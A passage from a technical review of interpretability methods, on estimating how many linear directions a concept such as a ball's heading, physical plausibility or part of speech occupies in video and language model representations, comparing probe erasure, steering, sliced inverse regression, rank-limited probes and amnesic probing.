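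so any prediction that a probe can make after the removal was already possible before it. The rises must therefore come from training or sampling, though it remains unexplained why only heading shows them.

With eight headings, the cross-covariance with the label has rank at most seven if heading is one-hot encoded, and at most two if it is encoded as sine and cosine. Removing at most seven directions is therefore enough to hide heading from every linear classifier with a convex loss, and removing two is enough to hide it from a least-squares probe of the kind used here. So 40, 80 and 136 cannot be the number of directions one must remove to hide heading from these probes.

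### Steering the decoded heading

The steering experiment provides separate evidence because it changes the representation and measures the effect on another probe's output. Joseph and colleagues fitted 25 successive probes on the 240 training clips. They then took 103 other clips and moved each representation, within the subspace of the fitted directions, to the position where all the steering probes would output 90 degrees. Finally, they applied a separate probe, trained only on the unedited representations of those 103 clips, to the edited ones.

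Before steering, this probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target and 4.9 degrees from the true headings. Steering with one to five probes left an average error above 50 degrees, while steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees. The paper also reports an error below 0.5 degrees after steering along all the probe directions. The 11.9-degree error is more informative about generalisation, because the reading probe was not used to choose the edit.

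The edit transfers to new clips and a new probe, and it works much better with 20 probes than with five. The July 2026 version of the study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that changing the decoded heading requires steering dozens of orthogonal probe dimensions together. This holds for steering along probe weights, but a different kind of edit needs far fewer directions.

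Write μ_j for the average representation of clips with heading j. To turn a clip from heading j to heading k, add μ_k − μ_j to its representation. A linear probe with coefficients W then changes its output by

$$(\mu_k-\mu_j)W = \mu_kW-\mu_jW$$

which is exactly the difference between its average outputs for the two headings. Any linear probe whose average outputs are right for both headings will therefore report heading k on average. Eight averages span at most seven dimensions of differences, so at most seven directions are enough. If the averages lie on a flat circle, two are enough. With 240 clips the averages would be noisy, as would a reading probe fitted to 103, so the result in practice would be less exact.

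Steering along a few probe directions may have had little effect because a probe's weights are a filter, in the sense introduced earlier. Steering along a filter changes another probe's output only to the extent that the two weight vectors align. Suppose two probes read heading equally well and have weight vectors of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.1. A push along the first changes the second's output by only a tenth as much as it changes the first's. Adding more probes gradually covers more of the second probe's weights, so the need for 20 probes may reflect how little the weights of probes trained on small samples align.

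Joseph and colleagues' own data on single neurons also suggest a compact arrangement. They modelled a neuron's activation as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta + \text{noise}$$

and found that most units in the MLP layers (the blocks of a transformer that process each position separately) were strongly tuned to heading by the end of the transition around layer 8. Their preferred headings covered the full circle. If every neuron followed this equation, the average activations for the different headings would all lie in one plane, however many neurons took part. A code spread over hundreds of neurons can thus have only two dimensions in its averages.

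One result seems to contradict this. When Joseph and colleagues manipulated only the circular subspace, the decoded heading hardly changed, so they looked for more dimensions. But they manipulated it in the MLP layers, whose output is only one contribution to the running total that later layers take as input. Earlier contributions may still have carried the old heading. Adding differences of averages to the whole representation would be a more direct test.

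The study also compares the subspaces for heading and plausibility. At layer 8, the 136 directions for heading capture 12.9% of the 15-dimensional subspace for plausibility, while a random 136-dimensional subspace would capture 13.3%. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two tasks don't share a variable. However, two noisy estimates of the same direction in 1,024 dimensions can be almost perpendicular, so one would also expect overlap at the random level if most of the counted directions were noise.

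Other findings don't depend on the number of directions. Speed is linearly readable from the early layers, while heading becomes readable only about a third of the way through the model. The researchers blocked attention between nearby patches in the layers where heading becomes readable. Blocking it in both space and time reduced R squared for heading from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on plausibility from 78.3% to 61.7%, while image classification accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is good evidence that local attention in those layers helps make heading readable. It doesn't show whether the resulting variable is compact, so the case against a physics engine loses most of the support it drew from the counts.

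### Two or three directions for plausibility

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) applied the same kind of erasure to plausibility in VideoMAE-base and found two or three directions. Joseph and colleagues found about 20 for plausibility, seven to ten times as many, although both studies use IntPhys. Alam instead compares the result with their even higher count for heading, which is a less direct comparison.

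| | V-JEPA 2 Large | VideoMAE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 24 layers, 1,024 coordinates | 12 layers, 768 coordinates |
| Videos | 80/20 split | 216 for training, 72 for validation, 72 for testing |
| Probe | Logistic, on all coordinates | Logistic, on 64 principal components |
| Fitting | Adam for 50 epochs, weight decay 0.0001 | L-BFGS with a ridge penalty (C = 1 in scikit-learn) |
| Accuracy before erasure | 78.3% in the attention test | 70.1% |
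| Stopping point | Accuracy below 55% | "Near chance", with no numerical threshold |
| Count | About 20 | 2 to 3 |

Any of these differences could contribute. A probe that starts at 70% accuracy is closer to chance than one that starts at 78%. L-BFGS, a standard optimiser for smooth convex problems, normally gets close to the penalised optimum, while a short run of Adam may not. The stopping point is also imprecise. On 72 videos, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% or even 60% could be due to chance.

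The principal components may matter more than they seem to, because they reduce noise in the fitted direction as well as limiting the count to 64 if the same components are used throughout. As a rough illustration, suppose plausibility lies along one direction, every coordinate has variance 1 within each class, and the best classifier is right 70% of the time. A researcher estimates the direction from the class means of 216 videos, half in each class, and removes it.

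| Coordinates | Angle between estimated and true direction | Best possible accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 46 degrees | 65% |
| 768 | 74 degrees | 69% |

Removing the first direction eliminates about a quarter of the advantage over guessing with 64 coordinates, but almost none of it with 768, assuming the true direction lies within the 64 components. A procedure that discards the other components can therefore find fewer directions for the same concept, videos and network.

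The networks may also differ, since VideoMAE-base is smaller and learns by reconstructing pixels. No experiment has separated these explanations. A useful first step would be to run both procedures on both networks with the same videos, then change the number of components, the optimiser and the stopping rule one at a time.

It is also uncertain how well these probes detect impossible physics. Alam reports an accuracy of 70.14% at layer 5 and 69.80% at layer 0. Those percentages match 202 and 201 correct answers out of the 288 training and validation videos, so the two layers differ by one video. Since the probe does almost as well at layer 0, after only the first transformer block, the result suggests that it may be using simple visual cues rather than information about physics that the network builds up over several layers.

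The matched pairs of possible and impossible videos in IntPhys can also mislead a probe. If one video is in the training set and its near-copy with the opposite label is in the validation set, the probe may get the second wrong because it has learned the first. That could explain why some of Alam's probes scored below 50%. For such probes, Alam reports one minus the accuracy. With 72 validation videos, a probe that only guesses would average about 55% after this correction. If the correction also applied during erasure, a reading of 55% would mean that erasure had left nothing for the probe to detect.

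*What, Where, and How* reports even weaker results. Its probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 scored near chance on four intuitive physics conditions (solidity, permanence, continuity and immutability). Repeated erasure can't count a concept's directions when the first probe is already near chance.

Alam takes the success of steering with a single vector as further support for a low dimension. The method adds α times the probe's unit-length weight vector to every token, and at α = 5 the probe classifies every test video as impossible. But the steering vector comes from the same layer 5 probe that classifies the videos. Adding αw/‖w‖ to a representation raises that probe's score by α‖w‖, so a large enough α will make it classify every test video as impossible, whatever the concept's dimension.

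Steering at layers 6 to 11 could not have affected the reading, because the reading came from layer 5 and computation runs forward. Alam nevertheless takes the lack of effect as evidence that the physics representation is localised earlier. Adding the vector at layers 0 to 4 also changed the reading at layer 5, which is more informative because it shows that the change survives the intervening layers.

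A probe on 64 principal components of VideoMAE-base distinguishes possible from impossible IntPhys videos about 70% of the time, and removing two or three directions eliminates most of what further probes can find. This result neither confirms nor refutes the count of 20 in V-JEPA 2.

### Hand contact in mixed coordinates

In August 2026, Jin and colleagues tested how much the coordinates matter in V-JEPA 2. They used the hand-contact label, with 1,600 still images for training and 200 for validation. For each image, they averaged the representation at layer 21, which gave 1,024 coordinates.

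As described in the discussion of units, they mixed and restandardised these coordinates before removing ten directions. They then converted the edited representations back to the original coordinates and scored a probe on them. Every probe therefore used the same coordinates and penalty, and only the coordinates used for erasure differed. Before any erasure, the predictions agreed to within rounding error.

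At a stretch ratio of ten, mixing raised the AUROC after ten removals from 0.599 to an average of 0.791 over five matrices. The 95% interval for the difference, from resampling the source videos, was 0.110 to 0.275. At a ratio of two, the interval still excluded zero, but only just (0.008 to 0.134). A researcher who stopped once AUROC fell below 0.6 would have finished by the tenth removal in the original coordinates, but would typically have continued in the mixed ones.

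Jin and colleagues tried 20 random rotations, and none changed any predicted probability by more than about four millionths. This rules out numerical error in the fitting as an explanation and fits the weaker premise about rotations from the previous section.

A fixed penalty might have suited one set of coordinates better than the other, so Jin and colleagues ran a stricter test. They used the three-part division of the data described earlier and chose a new penalty for each set of coordinates. Before erasure, AUROC was 0.822 in both sets. After ten removals, it was 0.665 without mixing and 0.776 with it. The mixed coordinates scored higher in all 25 combinations of five matrices and five divisions of the data, after one removal as well as after ten.

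Jin and colleagues call the visual study exploratory. They had also used the validation images to choose the layer and the penalty, and had already run 1,865 analyses on the official test set, so no untouched data remained. The 25 combinations reuse the same images, so they are not independent trials. The label is also a problem, because the presence of a marked object in an image almost determines whether the dataset records contact.

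The test shows that coordinates have a large effect on real features, but it doesn't estimate how many directions contact occupies or replicate the count for heading, which came from moving balls, a two-output probe and other layers. Jin and colleagues accept the findings on tuning, readability and steering as evidence about the network in its own coordinates, and object only to the count.

The comparison of metrics is relevant even to someone who accepts the network's own coordinates. After one removal with the covariance metric, AUROC for contact was 0.587, slightly lower than the 0.599 after ten removals with ordinary projection. On the video clips of touch, AUROC was still 0.778 after ten ordinary removals. With a covariance estimate averaged with a multiple of the identity, AUROC was 0.447, so the probe tended to rank new clips in the wrong order.

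Most of the ordinary rounds for contact therefore seem to remove what earlier rounds left behind. The same may be true of heading, and repeating Joseph and colleagues' count with the covariance metric would help test this. The test would need more than their 392 clips, because the covariance matrix of 392 points in 1,024 dimensions has no inverse, but the simulator that produced them can render more.

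## Estimating the sufficient dimension directly

Repeated erasure cannot measure the sufficient linear dimension, even with unlimited data. Statisticians have estimated this dimension since the early 1990s, mostly by studying how the representation changes with the label rather than predicting the label from the representation. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) explains that this inverse approach is much easier because the label is usually a single number, while the representation has many coordinates.

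### Sliced inverse regression

Li introduced sliced inverse regression (SIR) in 1991. As before, V is Cov(X) and μ is the mean of X.

1. Whiten the representations, which gives $Z = (X-\mu)V^{-1/2}$.
2. Divide the range of the label into H slices with about the same number of inputs in each.
3. Average Z within each slice. Call the average of slice h $m_h$, written as a row.
4. Combine the averages into one matrix, weighting each slice by its share $p_h$ of the inputs:

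$$M = \sum_{h=1}^{H} p_h\, m_h^\top m_h$$

5. Count the nonzero eigenvalues of M. Multiplying their eigenvectors by $V^{-1/2}$ gives directions in the original coordinates.

For the three thermometers, every slice average is a multiple of (1, 1, 1) before whitening, so the whitened averages lie on a line and M has rank 1. Step 5 returns the sufficient direction, (4, 2, 1). Each eigenvalue of M is the share of a projection's variance that lies between slices. Here, the one nonzero eigenvalue approaches 0.636 as the slices get narrower, which is the R squared of the best prediction. This share does not depend on units or mixing, so SIR gives a count of 1 in any coordinates, whereas repeated erasure gave up to three.

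SIR relies on the linearity condition, which requires the average of X given XB to be a linear function of XB, where B holds the sufficient directions. Normal and other elliptical distributions satisfy it. To see why it matters, express B in the whitened coordinates, with r perpendicular columns of length one. The condition then becomes E[Z | ZB] = ZBBᵀ. Since the rest of Z says nothing more about Y once ZB is known,

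$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid Y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid ZB]\,\big|\,Y\big] = \mathbb{E}[ZB\mid Y]\,B^\top$$

Every slice average is therefore a combination of the r columns of B, so the rank of M is at most r. Under this condition, SIR gives a lower bound on the sufficient dimension.

Without the linearity condition, SIR can also count too many directions. Suppose the two coordinates are S and S², and the label is a noisy rating of S. The first coordinate is sufficient, but the average of S² is high in the top and bottom slices and low in the middle. The slice averages therefore follow a curve through the plane, and M has rank 2. Networks that arrange a quantity along a curve, as language models do with numbers, could break the condition in the same way. But by Cook's earlier result, if the noise around the averages is normal with the same covariance for every label, SIR with enough slices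 gives exactly the sufficient dimension even when the condition fails.

### Choosing the rank from a sample

In a real sample, noise gives M almost as many nonzero eigenvalues as it can have, so the researcher must decide which ones to keep. *On expectile-assisted inverse regression estimation for sufficient dimension reduction* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which tests whether the dimension is 0 or larger than 0, then whether it is 1 or larger than 1, and so on, stopping at the first value m that the test does not reject. According to *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018), Li and Cook based their tests on the average of the d − m smallest eigenvalues, which should be close to zero if m directions are enough.

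For normal X, Li showed that n times the sum of these eigenvalues approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (d − m)(H − m − 1) degrees of freedom. With three thermometers, ten slices and 200 inputs, the test of m = 1 has 16 degrees of freedom. Noise alone would make the two smallest eigenvalues add up to about 0.08, and a researcher testing at the 5% level would add a second direction only if their sum exceeded 0.13. When X is far from normal, she can shuffle the labels many times to see how large the eigenvalues get by chance.

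The ladle estimator of Luo and Li avoids choosing a significance level. As *Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Random Objects* (2020) explains, it combines the eigenvalues with the stability of the eigenvectors. The researcher draws bootstrap samples (new samples drawn from the data with replacement) and compares the first k eigenvectors, B_k, with those from each new sample, B*_k, using

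$$1-\big|\det(B_k^\top B_k^{*})\big|$$

This instability is 0 if the two sets of eigenvectors span the same subspace and 1 if one subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the other. It tends to be large when k is too high, because the extra eigenvectors mostly reflect noise and change from sample to sample. When k is too low, the next eigenvalue is large. The estimate is the k that minimizes the sum of the instability and the rescaled next eigenvalue.

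### Concepts that slice averages miss

For a categorical label, sliced inverse regression (SIR) uses each category as a slice. Whitening does not change rank, so SIR estimates the rank of the cross-covariance. For a yes-or-no concept, that rank is at most 1, even if the sufficient dimension is larger.

SIR can also return 0 for a concept that is present. *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2019) notes that SIR finds no direction when the label depends on the predictors symmetrically about zero. For example, if the label is whether a standard normal variable S is more than 0.67 away from zero, both classes have an average of zero.

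Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which Cook and Weisberg proposed in 1991, solves this by using the covariance within each slice. After whitening, every direction has variance 1 overall. A direction unrelated to the label should also have variance 1 within every slice, so SAVE replaces M with

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} p_h\,\big(I-\mathrm{Cov}(Z\mid \text{slice } h)\big)^2$$

In the example, the variance of S is 0.14 in the class near zero and 1.86 in the other, so SAVE finds it. SAVE needs the linearity condition and also needs the covariance of X given XB to be constant. Both conditions hold when X is normal.

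| Label | Coordinates | Sufficient dimension | SIR | SAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Three thermometers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S₁ more than 0.67 from zero | S₁, S₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign of S₁ × S₂ | S₁, S₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S₁ + S₂² | S₁, S₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noisy rating of S | S, S² | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two skewed classes | One coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the coordinate of a "yes" input is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. The signs are reversed for "no" inputs. The coordinate determines the label, but neither method finds it because its mean and variance are the same in both classes.

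Kernel methods can detect any kind of dependence. *Kernel dimension reduction in regression* (2009) tests the definition of sufficiency itself, without a linearity condition. A kernel is a similarity function that implicitly describes each value by a long, often infinite, list of features. The method measures how much the features of Y still vary after one predicts them linearly from the features of X:

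$$\Sigma_{YY\mid X} = \Sigma_{YY}-\Sigma_{YX}\,\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{XY}$$

Here the Σ terms are covariances between features. Replacing X with XB never reduces the remaining variation. If the kernel is characteristic, meaning its features distinguish any two distributions, the variation stays the same exactly when XB is sufficient. *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction for compositional data* (2025) restates this result. The researcher fixes r, searches for the B that leaves the least variation, and then increases r until the remaining variation stops falling. The search can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and with limited data the result depends on the kernel's width.

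### What happens with thousands of coordinates

Cook's mussel example had four predictors, whereas a layer of a network may have 4,096 coordinates. To see what SIR does with so many, suppose a researcher shuffles the labels, so that there is nothing left to find. If n is greater than d, the H − 1 eigenvalues that can be nonzero then have an expected average of

$$\frac{d}{n-1}$$

| Coordinates | Inputs | Average eigenvalue for shuffled labels |
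|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,000 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.82 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 |

With 2,000 inputs and 1,024 coordinates, random labels thus produce eigenvalues nearly as large as the thermometers' 0.636. If there are no more inputs than coordinates, Cov(X) has no inverse, and using a generalised inverse instead makes all these eigenvalues equal 1. When n is somewhat larger than d, shuffling still gives a fair comparison, but real directions become hard to detect and the estimated ones inaccurate. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2015) shows that SIR recovers the right subspace in the limit only if d/n shrinks to zero. When there are more coordinates than inputs, it proposes screening the coordinates first. Screening assumes that only a few coordinates matter, and an invertible mixing of the coordinates can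 make that assumption false.

SAVE needs even more data. With 2,000 inputs in eight slices, each slice has 250 inputs, so its estimated covariance is zero in at least 775 of the 1,024 directions. SAVE would treat all of these directions as strongly related to the label. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) finds a similar contrast for continuous labels. SIR can work with only two inputs per slice, while SAVE does not converge if the number per slice stays fixed as the sample grows.

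A researcher can instead reduce the layer to its leading principal components first. This makes estimation practical, but the result is the sufficient dimension of those components, which may omit part of the concept.

### Averages that beat chance

Skipping the whitening also avoids the inverse covariance. Kumar and colleagues did this for their arithmetic concepts in layers with 4,096 coordinates. For each value of a concept with at least 30 correctly answered problems, they averaged the representations, subtracted the overall mean and multiplied the result by the square root of that value's share of the problems. They stacked the results into a matrix and chose its leading directions with the shuffled-label rule described earlier, using 1,000 shuffles and the 99th percentile.

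This estimates the cross-covariance rank under weaker assumptions than SIR, since it requires neither linearity nor normality. But unlike SIR, it doesn't first rescale directions by their variance, so the estimate depends on the coordinates. Shuffled averages vary most where the representation varies most, so a reliable difference along a low-variance direction may fall below the noise in the others.

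The median rank was nine, the most that a digit with ten values allows, so for many concepts the label may determine the count. The average was 18.3 and the maximum 199. Kumar and colleagues also ran a discriminant analysis (which, like SIR, compares variation between classes with the overall variation) in all 4,096 dimensions. They did not interpret its eigenvalues because they had only 0.7 to 2.4 problems per dimension. By the formula above, even with 2.4 problems per dimension, shuffled labels would give an average eigenvalue of 0.42 without a correction for small samples.

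In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) averaged the representations of all images that shared a value, such as the same size or horizontal position. Unordered concepts needed more principal components, but for ordered and continuous concepts, at most four captured these averages, and often two were enough. That is far fewer than the tens of directions that repeated erasure gave for a ball's heading, although the networks and variables differ. Averages ignore differences in spread, so the sufficient dimensions could be higher.

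### Probes with a limited rank

A more familiar approach for probing researchers is to limit the rank of the probe. For a label with m numbers or classes, the probe has a d-by-m coefficient matrix W. The researcher writes it as W = BC, where B is d-by-r and C is r-by-m, and fits both together:

$$\min_{B,C,b}\ \sum_i L\big(x_iBC+b,\;y_i\big)$$

The probe can then use only r projections of the representation. The researcher fits it for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, plots the held-out score against r, and looks for where the curve levels off.

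With squared loss, enough data and no penalty, the full solution is $V^{-1}\Sigma$, where Σ is the cross-covariance with the label. This solution has the same rank as Σ, so the curve levels off at that rank. The method thus measures the same quantity as averaging by class, but it also shows how much each further direction improves prediction. The researcher can therefore set a tolerance, such as the smallest r that comes within one percentage point of the best score. Accuracy may level off sooner. For example, if ten values lie at 1 to 10 along a line, one direction is enough to classify them all, because the score $jx - j^2/2$ is highest for the value j nearest to x. Uselis and colleagues prove that k concepts need at least k dimensions for perfect linear classification of every combination, however many values each concept has.

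To estimate the sufficient dimension, one can replace C with a flexible nonlinear classifier of the r projections. For the sign of S₁ × S₂, a logistic probe has zero coefficients at every rank, but a flexible classifier is right 75% of the time with one projection, onto (1, 1), and always right with two. This method tests the definition of sufficiency directly, provided that the classifier can learn the relation and that training finds a good B. However, the classifier may overfit when it is given all 1,024 coordinates. Its score there would then be too low, and the curve would seem to reach the best score at too small an r.

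### Structural and tensor-product probes

Hewitt and Manning used a rank limit in 2019 to study grammar. Their structural probe predicts how many steps apart two words are in a sentence's parse tree, the diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. It compares that number with

$$\lVert (x_i-x_j)B\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the representations of the two words. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, cite this probe as a case where a single direction is not a natural description of a concept but a quadratic function works. Hewitt and Manning varied the rank of B for the language models ELMo and BERT, and found no further gains in parsing accuracy beyond a rank of 64 or 128.

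Part of this rank comes from the label. Squared distances can match a tree exactly only if each link is a step of length one at right angles to all the others. A sentence of 20 words has 19 links, so an exact match needs 19 directions, whatever network produced the representations. The plateau therefore estimates how many projections this quadratic formula needs, and a different formula for the same tree might need fewer.

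In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (May 2026) show how a large set of probe directions can share a structure. They examined OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. One linear probe per square identifies with 99% accuracy whether the square is empty, holds a piece of the player to move or holds an opponent's piece. The 64 squares and three options give 192 coefficient vectors in a layer of 512 coordinates.

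The tensor-product probe replaces these vectors with three shared parts: a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each option, and a linear map that turns the representation into a table T. The score for option c on square s is

$$r_s^\top\, T\, f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per option, T has 52 × 2 = 104 entries. The probe still reaches 99% with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes.

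The three-way probes use at most 124 directions rather than 192, because each needs only two, or one for the four centre squares, which are never empty. The tensor-product probe uses the representation only through the 104 entries of T, so 104 directions are enough for 99% accuracy. Since this is only slightly fewer than 124, the shared structure lies mostly in how the directions relate to one another.

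Lee and colleagues also reduced the rank of the original probes by dropping the smallest singular values of their stacked coefficients. Accuracy was 85% at rank 80 and reached 99% at rank 120. This method overestimates the number of directions needed, since 104 already achieve 99%. It keeps the directions with the largest coefficients, whereas refitting at each rank would keep those that predict best.

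A probe of the same form also reached 99% on synthetic representations in which every combination of square and option had an unrelated random vector, so compression alone does not show that the network shares structure between squares. The learned square vectors give stronger evidence. How far apart two squares are in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in their vectors' cosine similarity for OthelloGPT and 24% for the synthetic representations. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself stores the board in this factorised form.

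### Banks of probes and sparse probes

The 192 Othello vectors are a bank, meaning a set of probes for the same layer. Lee and Kondor stack the k probes of a bank as the rows of a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of directions the bank can read, and moving an activation at right angles to all the rows leaves every probe's output unchanged. Lee and Kondor warn that a near-duplicate probe barely enlarges the span of the rows, though it usually raises the exact rank by one.

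The singular values show when this happens. If all k probes have length one and every pair has cosine similarity ρ, the squared singular values are

$$1+(k-1)\rho \ \text{ once}, \qquad 1-\rho \ \text{ for the other } k-1$$

With 20 probes and ρ = 0.99, one singular value is 4.45 and the other nineteen are 0.1. The exact rank is 20, but a sensible cutoff gives a rank of 1. The cutoff works only if the probes agree closely. With ρ = 0.25, one singular value is 2.4 and the other nineteen are 0.87, so the bank seems to span 20 directions even if all its probes are noisy estimates of one. The earlier study of English topics found a range for logistic directions that includes this value of ρ. A bank's rank therefore estimates the dimension of a set of concepts only when the researcher has estimated each probe accurately.

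A direction outside the span can still share information with it. Lee and Kondor built a bank for eight concepts, mostly kinds of harmful content. Only 1.4% of a separate probe for privacy violations lay within the bank's span, but the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.68 when they transferred it to another language model through the span alone.

Sparse probes limit the number of coordinates with nonzero coefficients instead of the rank. A probe for S needs one coordinate in (S, N) but two in (S + N, N), even though it reads a single direction in both cases. Lee and Kondor prove that, for products of linear projections, an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves a limit on rank but generally not a limit on the number of terms. In one of their tests, a quadratic probe restricted to 50 terms fell to an R squared of −18.3 when they changed the coordinates but kept the same choice of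 terms.

Counting coordinates makes sense when the coordinates themselves are of interest. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fitted sparse probes to sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as tense and sentiment. The probes' scores generally stopped improving at about ten features. This count measures how widely the autoencoder's dictionary splits a concept.

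## The directions a model uses

The estimates so far describe what someone could decode from a representation. To find out which directions the network itself uses, a researcher has to change the representation and see how the output changes.

A common way to do this is an interchange, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, which gives the representations x and x′ at the same layer. She chooses a subspace, with orthogonal projection P, and copies the part of x′ that lies in it into x:

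$$\tilde x = x + (x'-x)P$$

The later layers then continue from x̃. If the subspace contains everything the model uses about the concept, the model should behave as if the first input had the second input's value of the concept. The used dimension is the smallest rank of P for which the model does so on every pair of inputs.

### Three models with the same thermometers

Suppose the representation is again the three thermometer readings. The direction (4, 2, 1) is sufficient for these readings, and the best R squared is 0.64. Neither fact depends on the model that receives the readings, but the used dimension does, as three possible models show.

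| What the model reads | Used dimension | R squared for temperature from what it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Only the third thermometer | 1 | 0.20 |
| The first thermometer for one output, the third for another | 2 | 0.56 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 |

The first model uses one direction, (0, 0, 1), which is 77 degrees away from the sufficient direction, (4, 2, 1). If the room warms by one degree, every reading rises by 1. Copying only the part of this change along (4, 2, 1) raises the third reading by 1/3, so the model responds a third as strongly as it would to real warming.

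To derive the used dimension for such models, collect the weights with which the model reads x as the columns of a matrix M. After an interchange, the model receives

$$\tilde xM = xM + (x'-x)PM$$

These models use only temperature readings, so the result should equal x′M. If the differences x′ − x span the whole space, this equality requires PM = M, so the rank of P must be at least the rank of M. Projecting onto the column space of M meets this condition with the minimum rank. M has rank 1, 2 and 0 in the three models.

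The count of 2 assumes an interchange between real inputs, whose noise also differs. If the researcher instead adds the same amount to all three readings, she moves the representation along a single direction, (1, 1, 1), and both outputs of the second model respond correctly. So steering with an average difference can work with fewer directions than the model uses.

Saurez and colleagues prove that the information a linear reader in a transformer extracts lies in a subspace fixed by the reader's weights, whatever the context. This limits what one reader can use but barely constrains a whole network, because the output weights for 32,000 words will usually span all 4,096 dimensions of a layer. A nonlinear reader can also use information that no linear probe finds, as in the paper's experiment with modular division.

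### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used training data in which a given property could not help with the task. In one version every main verb was in the past tense, in another every subject was singular, and in a third every object was singular. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs.

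The table gives the probe accuracy for one type of recurrent network. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe was a small neural network, so these scores can reflect nonlinear information as well as linear. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the same type of network started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

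Probes can detect properties that the task doesn't require, but a property that was useless in training may still affect the output. Training only on past-tense sentences does not penalise weights that respond to tense, so the network's output might change if a verb were put in the present. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on the property and check whether the output changes.

### Amnesic probing

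Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced such an intervention in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased a property from BERT's final representation by iterative nullspace projection and then had BERT predict the word at that position. If BERT uses the property, BERT's accuracy should fall.

Erasing many directions can do damage whichever ones are chosen, so the researchers also erased the same number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

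| Property | Classes | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 19 | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
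| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five, which is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but erasing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085).

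Elazar and colleagues also tested whether erasing a property had removed other information. They gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. This restored most of the accuracy for fine-grained parts of speech, to 92.7%, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 73.8%, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other useful information.

The number of directions removed is far above the guarding rank. Hiding twelve parts of speech from linear predictors takes at most 11 directions, but the procedure removed 264. All six numbers are multiples of the number of classes because the paper counts one direction per class in each round. In a second experiment, where BERT predicted masked words, the count of removed directions reached 820 for grammatical relations, although the representation has only 768 coordinates. Erasure and random removal gave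 the same accuracy there, 4.67%, because both had removed nearly all of the representation.

### When random directions mislead

Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional space leaves, on average, 1 − k/d of any vector's squared length. With 22 directions out of 768, this is 97%, so this random control will rarely affect anything the model uses. A small erasure that also has no effect may have missed the directions the model uses.

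Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested this with a task where they knew which properties determine the answer. Each example replaces one noun phrase in a sentence with another, and the task is to determine whether the original sentence implies the new one. "Ann has a poodle" implies "Ann has a dog", but "Ann has no dog" implies "Ann has no poodle". The answer depends only on the relation between the two phrases and on whether the context reverses the implication.

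They erased these properties from the final representation of several language models. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for a version of RoBERTa that started with an accuracy of 79.8% on the task.

| Property erased | Change in probe accuracy | Change in the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | −40.4 | +0.1 |
| Whether the context reverses the implication | −46.2 | −0.1 |
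| Both together | −44.0 | +0.3 |
| The correct answer itself | −37.5 | −1.6 |

Amnesic probing would imply that the model doesn't use the answer or either of the two properties that determine it. Another version of RoBERTa lost 16.5 points when Rozanova and colleagues erased the answer, but it too lost almost nothing when they erased either property alone. They suspect that the procedure removes too little from a representation with many redundant coordinates.

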